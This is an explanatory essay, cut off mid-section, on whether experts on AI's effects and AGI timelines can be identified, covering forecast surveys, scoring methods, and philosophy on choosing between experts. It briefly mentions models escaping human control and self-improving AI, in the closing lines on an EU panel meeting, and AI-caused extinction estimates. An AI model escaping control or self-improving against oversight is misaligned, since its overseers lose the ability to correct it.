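# Can society recognise genuine experts on AI's impacts and AI forecasting, and how could expertise be shown?

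## What would an expert on AI's effects know, and why is that hard for others to check?

People who advise governments, companies and the public about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly make claims about the future. They say when machines will match people at most kinds of work, what will then happen to jobs and economic growth, and how likely a catastrophe is. An expert on AI's effects, if any exist, answers these questions better than other people do. Engineers at AI companies, economists, professional forecasters and philosophers all claim some of this expertise, but their predicted dates differ by decades.

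### The spread of forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2026, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thinks the median date is as likely to be too early as too late. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. By 10 November the group's forecasts were earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning that a company would rather do its research with such AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028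 range from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years.

The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median specialist puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. Superforecasters, generalists selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments rather than subject knowledge, put it in 2047. A larger survey by the research group AI Impacts gives an earlier date or a far later one, depending on the wording. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 1,580 researchers surveyed gave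 even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their even-odds year for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098.

These groups are answering different questions. The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. The 2050 date is conditional on all this happening before 2100, which the median specialist considers 80% likely. The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report.

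Definitions explain only part of the gap, though, because the forecasters also disagree in substance. The AI Futures group's white-collar milestone requires systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher bar for ability than the Institute sets, yet the group gives it a substantial chance of being met before 2028. The Institute's median specialist gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. People who took METR's report seriously also disagree with one another. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

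Estimates of danger vary as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and the panel's specialists as giving a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. These estimates again cover different events and periods. Choosing only people with credentials does little to narrow the range, because they also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's first forecasts and found that about half of the total variation came from differences between specialists and the other half from each specialist's own uncertainty.

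### Four abilities under one name

Part of the trouble is that "AI expert" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

One kind of expertise is the ability to build AI systems. An engineer who trains large models knows which methods failed last month and what the next training run will cost, but she may still misjudge how AI affects her own work. In a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI than without it, yet believed they had been 20% faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result. Language models drafted that study, under human direction and review, for the research organisation RAND. The tools have improved since the trial, and AI Futures Project cites METR measurements of a modest speed-up, between 1.04 and 1.2 times. Even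 so, the programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down on tasks in their own trade that they had just finished.

Knowing a field that AI affects is different from knowing AI itself. A labour economist knows how firms took up earlier technologies and how long that took, but may know little about the next model. Both she and the engineer have domain expertise, meaning deep knowledge of a subject, whether or not it leads to accurate predictions. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues gave the same scenarios of AI progress to 69 economists, 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy specialists and 38 superforecasters. Klement, who writes for investors, reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that even in the scenario of rapid AI progress, only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. So people can agree on how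 fast AI will progress and still disagree about its effect on the economy. Klement suspects the industry of talking up its own business, which is possible, and he also reports large disagreement within every group.

Forecasting skill is the ability to give probabilities for future events that score better than those of other people or a simple rule. It doesn't require a degree. Superforecasters have shown this skill on the questions researchers have tested them on, most of which resolve within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

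An expert would also need judgement about cases without precedent. For example, if AI systems take over AI research, progress might keep accelerating, or shortages of chips and data might hold it back. There are no past cases to count, so anyone predicting the outcome has to weigh arguments. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions on such matters. They compare the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners have not yet agreed on what counts as evidence. Nobody has a score for this kind of judgement, and it is far from clear which profession would do best.

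Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give domain expertise relative to forecasting skill on AGI. In a pilot survey on how AI might speed up AI research, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute kept eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters in separate groups, which seems the sensible choice while the weights are unknown.

### Doing the work and talking about it

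In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a distinction that helps to explain why outsiders confuse these abilities. Contributory expertise is what a person needs to do the work of a field, such as running a physics experiment. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of the field without the ability to do the work. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may come to answer technical questions much as a physicist would, though she still could not run the experiment. Collins and Evans argue that she could not learn this by reading alone, because much of it is tacit and comes only through conversation with practitioners. They regard interactional expertise as real expertise, and peer review often depends on it because reviewers tend to come from neighbouring specialisms.

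Much public commentary on AI comes from people in the sociologist's position, and some of it is very good. But most listeners can judge only by how someone talks, and both the model-builder and the well-connected commentator can talk fluently about AI. Neither kind of expertise makes someone good at forecasting. The scheme also assumes a community of practitioners whom a newcomer could join. Machine learning and labour economics have such communities, but nobody has yet worked in an economy with AGI, so the most consequential questions have no experienced practitioners to learn from.

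### Why weather forecasters can prove themselves

Weather forecasting shows what it takes to check someone's claim to know the future. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for Monday, 30% for Tuesday and 60% for Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. By Thursday she has three resolved questions, meaning that the outcomes are known and her forecasts can be scored. Those forecasts and outcomes make up her track record.

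The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

- Monday: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Tuesday: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Wednesday: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The average is about 0.16, and lower is better. That score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. If it rains locally on one day in three, someone who forecasts a one-third chance of rain every day scores 0.22 on the same three days. She did better than that, but three days are far too few to rule out luck.

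Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on a third of days, a forecaster who always says "one third" is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers can check calibration in fields far from meteorology, provided that the questions resolve. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the rates at which events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

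Weather forecasters work in unusually good conditions for both developing expertise and proving it. They find out every day whether they were right, and each year they get hundreds of results from many separate weather systems. "Rain" has an agreed meaning, and a forecast doesn't affect the weather. Listeners don't need to trust the forecaster's motives, because they can check the forecast by looking outside. People who forecast AGI have not had this kind of feedback to learn from.

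### What is missing in the case of AI

Forecasts about AI are hard to check because the outcomes come late, if at all. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Some forecasts may never be settled. The AI Futures Project said in August 2026 that its dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing at government policy, and it may be right, but if companies or governments slow development, missing those dates won't count against the forecast.

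Forecasters can build a record on nearer-term questions. The Institute's panel forecast how long a software task, measured in skilled human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median specialist said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A good record on such questions may not carry over to AGI, and skill may not carry over even between questions that look closely related. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this policy passes, how likely is that result?) than on ordinary ones. Much of what governments want to know about AI takes this conditional form.

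A long list of resolved AI questions may also provide less evidence of expertise than its length suggests, because one underlying trend drives so many of the answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over 18 months, superforecasters most of all. Somebody with a single hunch that progress would be faster than expected would have beaten most of them on many questions, but this should count as closer to one correct prediction than to many separate ones.

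Vague claims are also hard to check. As Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the less definite a statement is, the more likely it is to come out true. Almost any outcome would fit a pundit's claim that AI will "transform society". In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained of such vagueness and wrote a dated, quantitative scenario instead. Some readers misunderstood the date, and the team later had to add a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecaster thinks AGI could take much longer, so critics who treat the year in the title as the median are judging a forecast the team did not make.

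Many of the people who know most about AI's effects have something to gain from what they say, and their employers hold the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's November report, saying it could help competitors. METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Sarma and colleagues describe an older case in which OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Still, a claim can be true even if the speaker gains from it. Todd estimates that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, so anyone who dismissed them as salesmen would have done worse than someone who half believed them.

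Forecasts of AI can also change what happens, unlike forecasts of rain. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 dates together with a call to pause or slow frontier development. If the call succeeds, no superhuman AI researcher will appear in 2027, and sceptics could say that none was ever coming.

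### Having expertise and being able to show it

Whether anyone has expertise on AI's effects is a separate question from whether other people can find out who has it. Collins and Evans treat expertise as an ability that a person has or lacks, whatever anyone else believes. Many scholars of science had instead treated it as a status that others confer, and on that view the two questions barely differ. On Collins and Evans's view, a forecaster might understand AI better than all her rivals but have no way to show it until 2045, while a rival with a fine reputation understands very little.

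Whether expertise exists is a separate question from whether outsiders can recognise it. If no group of forecasters could beat a simple baseline on AI questions, that would be a reason to doubt that the skill exists. Anthropic's redactions only make expertise harder for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and may now know more about the pace of its research than anyone outside the industry. Readers of the published version must decide whether to believe them or their critics without seeing the data, a hard case of what the philosopher Alvin Goldman described as the novice's problem of choosing between experts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

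## What signs do people go by when experts disagree, and do the signs go with accuracy?

Suppose a legislator is hearing evidence on AI and jobs. An engineer who trains large models tells her that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and a labour economist tells her that this will take decades. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice like her can have good reason to believe one witness over the other without first becoming an expert. Another expert could check the claims against their own knowledge of the subject. The legislator knows too little to do that, so she has to judge which witness is more credible.

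Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

He was asking what a novice could reasonably conclude from each sign. Finding out whether people who show the signs are more accurate takes evidence, and researchers have tested only some of them.

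Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert", for someone who knows the debate about a field's main questions but not the answers. Such an expert may have read every published AGI forecast and every objection to those forecasts, and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

### Arguments

Much of what experts say in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check whether it's true. An engineer may tell a legislator that a trend in model performance will hold for three more years. The legislator can't tell whether it will, or whether AI could then do office work, but she can watch the engineer debate an economist who disagrees. If the engineer answers every objection and the economist doesn't answer the engineer's, Goldman thinks the legislator has some reason to believe that the engineer knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth delivery,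 since well-coached witnesses have that too.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that counting answered objections works any better. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He points out that in disputes over climate change, both sides seem to laypeople to have good replies. Grundmann, in *Experts*, is just as sceptical, because a quack can do as well as an expert if the legislator counts every reply, and she needs expertise to count only the good ones.

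Levy and Grundmann seem right about AI, where both sides have rehearsed their arguments for years. The engineer can extend a graph, the economist can list inventions that took decades to spread, and each has an answer ready for the other. Levy accepts that a debate may expose a witness who has barely studied the subject, but a debate does little to tell apart two witnesses who have both studied it for years.

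### Agreement

The legislator could instead ask which witness has more experts on her side. Goldman warns that this count can mislead, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is very reliable, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

He shows why with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The amount depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. If two experts, X and Y, both assert H, the likelihood ratio is the product of two parts:

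- for X: P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)
- for Y: P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X would assert H with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. X's part is then 2, and a listener who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or about 67%. What Y adds depends on how Y came to agree:

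- Y worked separately and is as reliable as X. Y's part is also 2, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.
- Y repeats whatever X says. Y would assert H whether or not it was true, so Y's part is 1 and the listener stays at 67%.
- Y follows X 80% of the time, regardless of whether H is true. Y's part is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is again 1, and the listener stays at 67%.
- Y checks X's reasoning, and agrees 80% of the time if H is true but 60% of the time if it is false. Y's part is about 1.33, and the listener moves to about 73%.

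Someone who follows X only some of the time adds no evidence by agreeing, even if she looks independent, unless she is more likely to agree when X is right. If ten experts worked separately and were all as reliable as X, their agreement would bring the odds that they are right to about 1,000 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for X and nine followers.

Goldman argues that a second expert can support a first expert's view by reaching it from separate evidence, or by looking for faults in the first expert's reasoning and finding none. So when experts disagree, the smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

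This matters for the many forecasts of AGI that have moved earlier in recent years. Sarma and colleagues found such a shift in expert surveys, in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. They treat these as independent methods whose agreement strengthens the signal, though they say all have significant limitations. Their independence is doubtful, because people who trade in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and everyone follows the same product launches. Likewise, when forecasters bring their dates forward after reading the same METR report, their agreement doesn't test METR's estimate, even if each of them read it critically. The common shift is good evidence that forecasters have seen something new, but weaker evidence that their new dates are right.

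Levy thinks a novice usually can't find out who has copied whom. Scientists constantly depend on one another, and for good reason. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and she drops whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Only someone who knows the field can tell this healthy reliance from herding. People who reject a consensus know this, and they often attribute the agreement to groupthink rather than deny that most experts disagree with them.

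Grundmann is more hopeful. He thinks agreement among experts is the best sign available to laypeople, though they need some other way to know whose agreement counts. He suggests going by membership of the scientific community. When science works properly, the community admits only trained or talented people, makes them compete and rewards critical thinking, so its members are experts at least in a minimal sense. He thinks laypeople should trust them by default and stop if they learn that a field has broken these standards.

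His advice works best where scientists agree, as they do about the causes of climate change, but they disagree about AGI. It is also unclear which field the experts should come from. The legislator could poll machine-learning researchers, economists or both, and her choice would affect the answer. Much of the relevant research happens inside companies that publish only part of it, so outsiders can't easily check whether the standards Grundmann relies on are met.

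### Credentials and standing

Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement too, because the examiners certify that a student has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or believes, what they consider the basic facts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose 2011 paper Levy discusses, ranks people by such signs. She places people with a doctorate above those with a master's degree, active researchers above those who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards higher still.

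Levy objects that in long-running disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials. AI is a clear example. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the methods behind today's systems. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea, so nobody can settle the disagreement by comparing their awards.

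Credentials might still be useful when they differ between experts. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether the people with the highest standing in a field give the most accurate answers. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in areas such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. Some were relative novices, and others had decades of experience. Participants first described their backgrounds to one another. Each then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer test questions about the field. A participant's standing was the average rating their colleagues gave them.

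The participants then estimated the answers to between five and ten factual questions drawn from sources such as regulatory databases and results not yet published. They answered privately, saw one another's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and then answered again.

Workshop participants agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, where 1 is perfect agreement. In some workshops, most participants didn't know each other and had only introductions of about a minute to go on. Ratings also rose with years of experience.

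But the ratings were a poor guide to who did well. The correlations between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that better-regarded people made smaller errors. None was statistically significant.

Standing may still be related to accuracy. After discussion, the correlation was below zero in five of the six workshops and averaged about −0.2. With groups of 13 to 25 people and no more than ten questions, the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship. They also compared specialists with one another, not with the public, and they cite earlier work in which experts generally beat laypeople on facts in their own area. But a listener who simply picked the most respected person in the room would probably have gained little, since the average of the group's final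 answers did about as well as that person or better in every workshop but one. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the most accurate people was to test them.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts between the 1980s and 2003 from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible outcomes: no change, more of something or less of it. Overall the experts did about as well as if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than simple statistical baselines. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Doctorates and years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

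The most famous experts tended to forecast worse, and those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock explained this by how experts think. He called some experts hedgehogs, because they apply one big idea to everything, and others foxes, because they draw on many ideas and often change their minds. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs give bolder and simpler answers, which suit television. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions within their own specialism, which gives some reason to doubt forecasts about AI that rest on one grand theory.

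Critics of expertise sometimes overstate what this study found. The experts easily beat a group of undergraduates, so knowing something about politics did help. Tetlock later stressed that they also beat chance on questions about the next year or so, and that their advantage faded over three to five years. He did not study AI, but there is no obvious reason why AI commentary would be free of the same pressures. A producer who wants a guest on AI and jobs will prefer the engineer who says "2030" to one who gives a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2045.

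### What AI researchers say about AI

AI researchers seem the natural people to ask about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest an audience but so far off that few people will remember to check. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later reported an error in that comparison, so it is weak evidence about the experts. The collection also couldn't show who was most accurate, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

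Surveys have since given a much larger and less haphazard sample. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents about every task and others about every occupation, using the same two questions that later gave the dates of 2042 and 2098. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

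The gap has appeared in every edition of the survey. The figures for the newest edition come from the Portfolio news report.

| Edition | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| Newest | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

To get the dates for the 2016 to 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call these dates medians, but this does not necessarily mean that half the researchers named an earlier year.

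They don't know what causes the gap. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Or they may have felt that an occupation is more than a set of tasks.

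A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that can do every task, the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years when the years were fixed, but within 17 years when the probabilities were fixed. The researchers also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years.

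This shows that many of the researchers don't hold a settled view that a survey can simply record. We can't yet tell whether they are wrong, because the dates they predicted for both milestones are still in the future. A journalist could use the 2023 results to defend a headline saying that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything within 24 years, or one saying that they expect it to take 93. The legislator should ask to see the exact question before she gives the answer any weight.

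In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. If where people trained shapes what they expect, agreement among people who trained in the same place should count for less. Researchers' seniority made little difference to the chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

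### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust a witness who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Even without lying, a witness's interests can bias their opinion. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

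It's unclear how much of this striking difference was caused by bias. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, or left bad results unpublished. Either way, knowing who had paid would have helped a reader predict what a report would say, but not whether it was true.

This is harder to apply to AI because almost everyone who speaks about it has a stake in it. An executive who says AGI is near may attract investors, a campaigner who says it is dangerous may attract donors, and an author who says it is all hype has books to sell. The engineer's salary depends on the industry, and the economist may have spent a career defending the view that technologies spread slowly. Goldman's rule applies only when the evidence of bias is all on one side, so here the legislator would have to compare the biases. Levy thinks that comparing them also takes expertise. He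 accepts that climate scientists are under less distorting pressure than industry-funded sceptics, but he doesn't think a novice who seriously wondered whom to trust could establish this for herself.

Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field. Researchers who compete with other fields for money might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. Consulting more of them would then only repeat the error. Machine learning is an obvious candidate for this bias, because it attracts money and talent when people expect rapid progress. Economists may instead share habits that make them too slow to expect a break with the past.

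If the legislator knows about an interest, she can tell which way any error is likely to run, but not how large it is or whether there is one.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past claims without already knowing the right answers, because a statement that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. Few people now could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that the person knows something others don't, without understanding how they make the predictions.

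A success is also less likely to be a lucky guess when there are many possible answers. Goldman's example is landing a spacecraft on the Moon, where almost any other series of steps would have failed. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she can extend some trust to the people they train and recommend.

Some claims about AI become checkable in the same way. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when AI would be able to fold laundry and when it would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch. Only specialists could say much about either in advance, but a layperson can see whether a machine has folded the laundry. Most predictions that matter to the legislator are harder to check. If office employment falls by 10%, the engineer will say that AI caused it, and the economist may blame a recession.

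Levy illustrates this problem with a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. You can tell whether the new ones work, but not whether you needed them. He says experts still argue over whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the death rate, even though deaths are among the easiest things to count. Grundmann adds that many fields don't make predictions at all, and that laypeople often can't understand the results in the fields that do. Even a record with no wrong predictions has to be long to rule out luck.

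Even if everyone could see a complete and correctly scored record for every expert, things could still go wrong, as Huang found with a computer model in *Track Records*. The agents in the model are scientists who judge one another, so it applies to laypeople only indirectly, through those who trust whichever scientists other scientists respect.

The scientists are trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round every scientist does the following:

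1. She tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs. She makes errors in doing so, and some scientists make larger errors than others.
2. She looks at everyone's track record, which is the average Brier score of their past predictions of the tosses.
3. She takes the average opinion of the scientists with the best records. Depending on how open-minded she is, she consults between 5% and 50% of the community.
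4. She combines that average with her own view. Some scientists give most weight to their own evidence and others to their colleagues.

Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists rank one another by track record but never learn from those they respect, and there respect soon went to the scientists with the most accurate beliefs. When the scientists also learned from those they respected, the community's beliefs became less accurate on average, and respect became a much worse guide to who was right.

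Luck in the early rounds was the main cause. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. From then on, the records barely distinguish one scientist from another. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% and one who says 72% will get almost identical scores.

The results improved a great deal when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. They improved less when half the scientists chose whom to consult at random, because those scientists sometimes learned from people with poor records. Huang notes that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gave much more optimistic results. The scientists in that model learn slowly whom to trust and see only the results of the colleagues they consult, so an early fluke is less likely to spread.

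A coin-tossing model can't show that AI forecasters behave this way, but they could easily do so. They publish their predicted dates, read one another and pay special attention to anyone who made a good early call. If others start to follow a lucky forecaster, their records will come to resemble hers, and a legislator who sees ten similar records may mistake them for ten independent judgements. Forecasters could reduce the problem by writing down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's.

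### Does it take expertise to use the signs?

Levy's objections to the separate signs add up to a general argument that a novice who is truly unsure whom to trust cannot use them to find out. He agrees that the signs are relevant and that people use them. But the novice would need to know the field to give less weight to agreement that comes from copying, compare two people's conflicts of interest or decide whether a past success is relevant.

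Levy compares a novice who chooses between two experts in a lasting dispute to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field outside her own. For example, an expert on how viruses evolve trespasses if she decides, from her own reading of the evidence, that lockdowns do more harm than good. She may have a good mind and years of scientific training, but she is usually less reliable than people who work on that question. Levy argues that if experts go wrong when they judge disputes in other people's fields, novices can hardly expect to do better.

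Levy thinks that when people believe they are applying the signs, they are extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will accept the experts it invites. Climate sceptics check credentials and funding too, but they begin from unreliable sources. If Levy is right, whether a reader finds the engineer's credentials impressive or suspicious will depend on whether they already believe that AI companies are honest.

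The idea of trespassing is useful for AI because so much commentary on it crosses fields. An engineer trespasses when she predicts unemployment, as does an economist who says what the next model will be unable to do. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their own survey respondents, who are experts in AI research but may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical influences on AI. Of the researchers asked, 55% said that misunderstandings of AI research explain people's concerns about future risks to a large extent or almost entirely. But 38% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

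But experts can only trespass on a field that belongs to others, and it isn't clear which field covers the question of when AI will transform the economy. Even in climate science, it can be hard to tell who is trespassing. Levy mentions William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser, but climate science relies on physicists, so his profession alone doesn't settle whether he is one. Levy also reports Nathan Ballantyne's view that some trespassers can defend themselves by showing that their skills carry over to the new field. Forecasting AI probably requires some people to work outside their own fields. Sarma and colleagues want more of this, and recommend bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians to challenge shared assumptions.

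Levy's general argument is partly convincing, because prizes, institutes and fluent speakers can't settle a dispute when both sides have them. But he sets a high standard by asking whether the signs can show that one novice is trusting well and another badly. The legislator may need much less. If a sign raises her confidence in the economist from 50% to 60%, that could reasonably affect how much money she sets aside for retraining. Goldman claimed only this kind of partial help, and said he had no procedure for resolving every case.

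Levy concedes that judging a dispute can also take less knowledge than answering the question from scratch. The legislator could ask the engineer and the economist what they agree on, which might be that the answer depends mainly on how quickly firms reorganise their work. She could then look for evidence on that narrower point and ask each what they expect to see within a year.

Levy is least convincing on track records. He says that disputes tend not to last where records are public and easy to understand, so if the records could settle a dispute, people would already have used them. This is plausible for old controversies such as climate change or evolution. But many of the dated, numerical forecasts about AI are only a few years old, and new questions resolve every month, so a novice in 2027 will be able to check claims that nobody could check in 2025. Levy's argument gives her no reason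 to ignore that evidence, though she will still need to ask whether forecasters who did well on those questions are likely to be right about the one she cares about.

Levy proposes improving novices' surroundings instead of coaching them. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and traders developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges so that people could trust a stranger's goods or credit. He wants something similar for knowledge, which would give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts more visible than charlatans. For AI, somebody would have to decide which forecasters and researchers deserve the wider reach, and would face the legislator's problem on behalf of everyone else.

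## How do governments, courts and journalists choose whom to treat as an AI expert?

Some institutions decide on the public's behalf who counts as an expert on AI. The European Union and the United Nations have each appointed a panel of scientists, a federal judge in California has ruled on what one computer scientist could tell a jury, and editors choose whom to quote. They rely mostly on signs that Goldman listed, especially credentials, standing and freedom from conflicts of interest. Neither panel's rules require candidates to show how accurate their past predictions were.

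### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Commission has appointed a panel to help enforce the EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. Members advise on how to test these models and which of them carry "systemic risk". By majority vote, they can also send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a model. Some of this work calls for foresight. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models and the prospect of self-improving AI.

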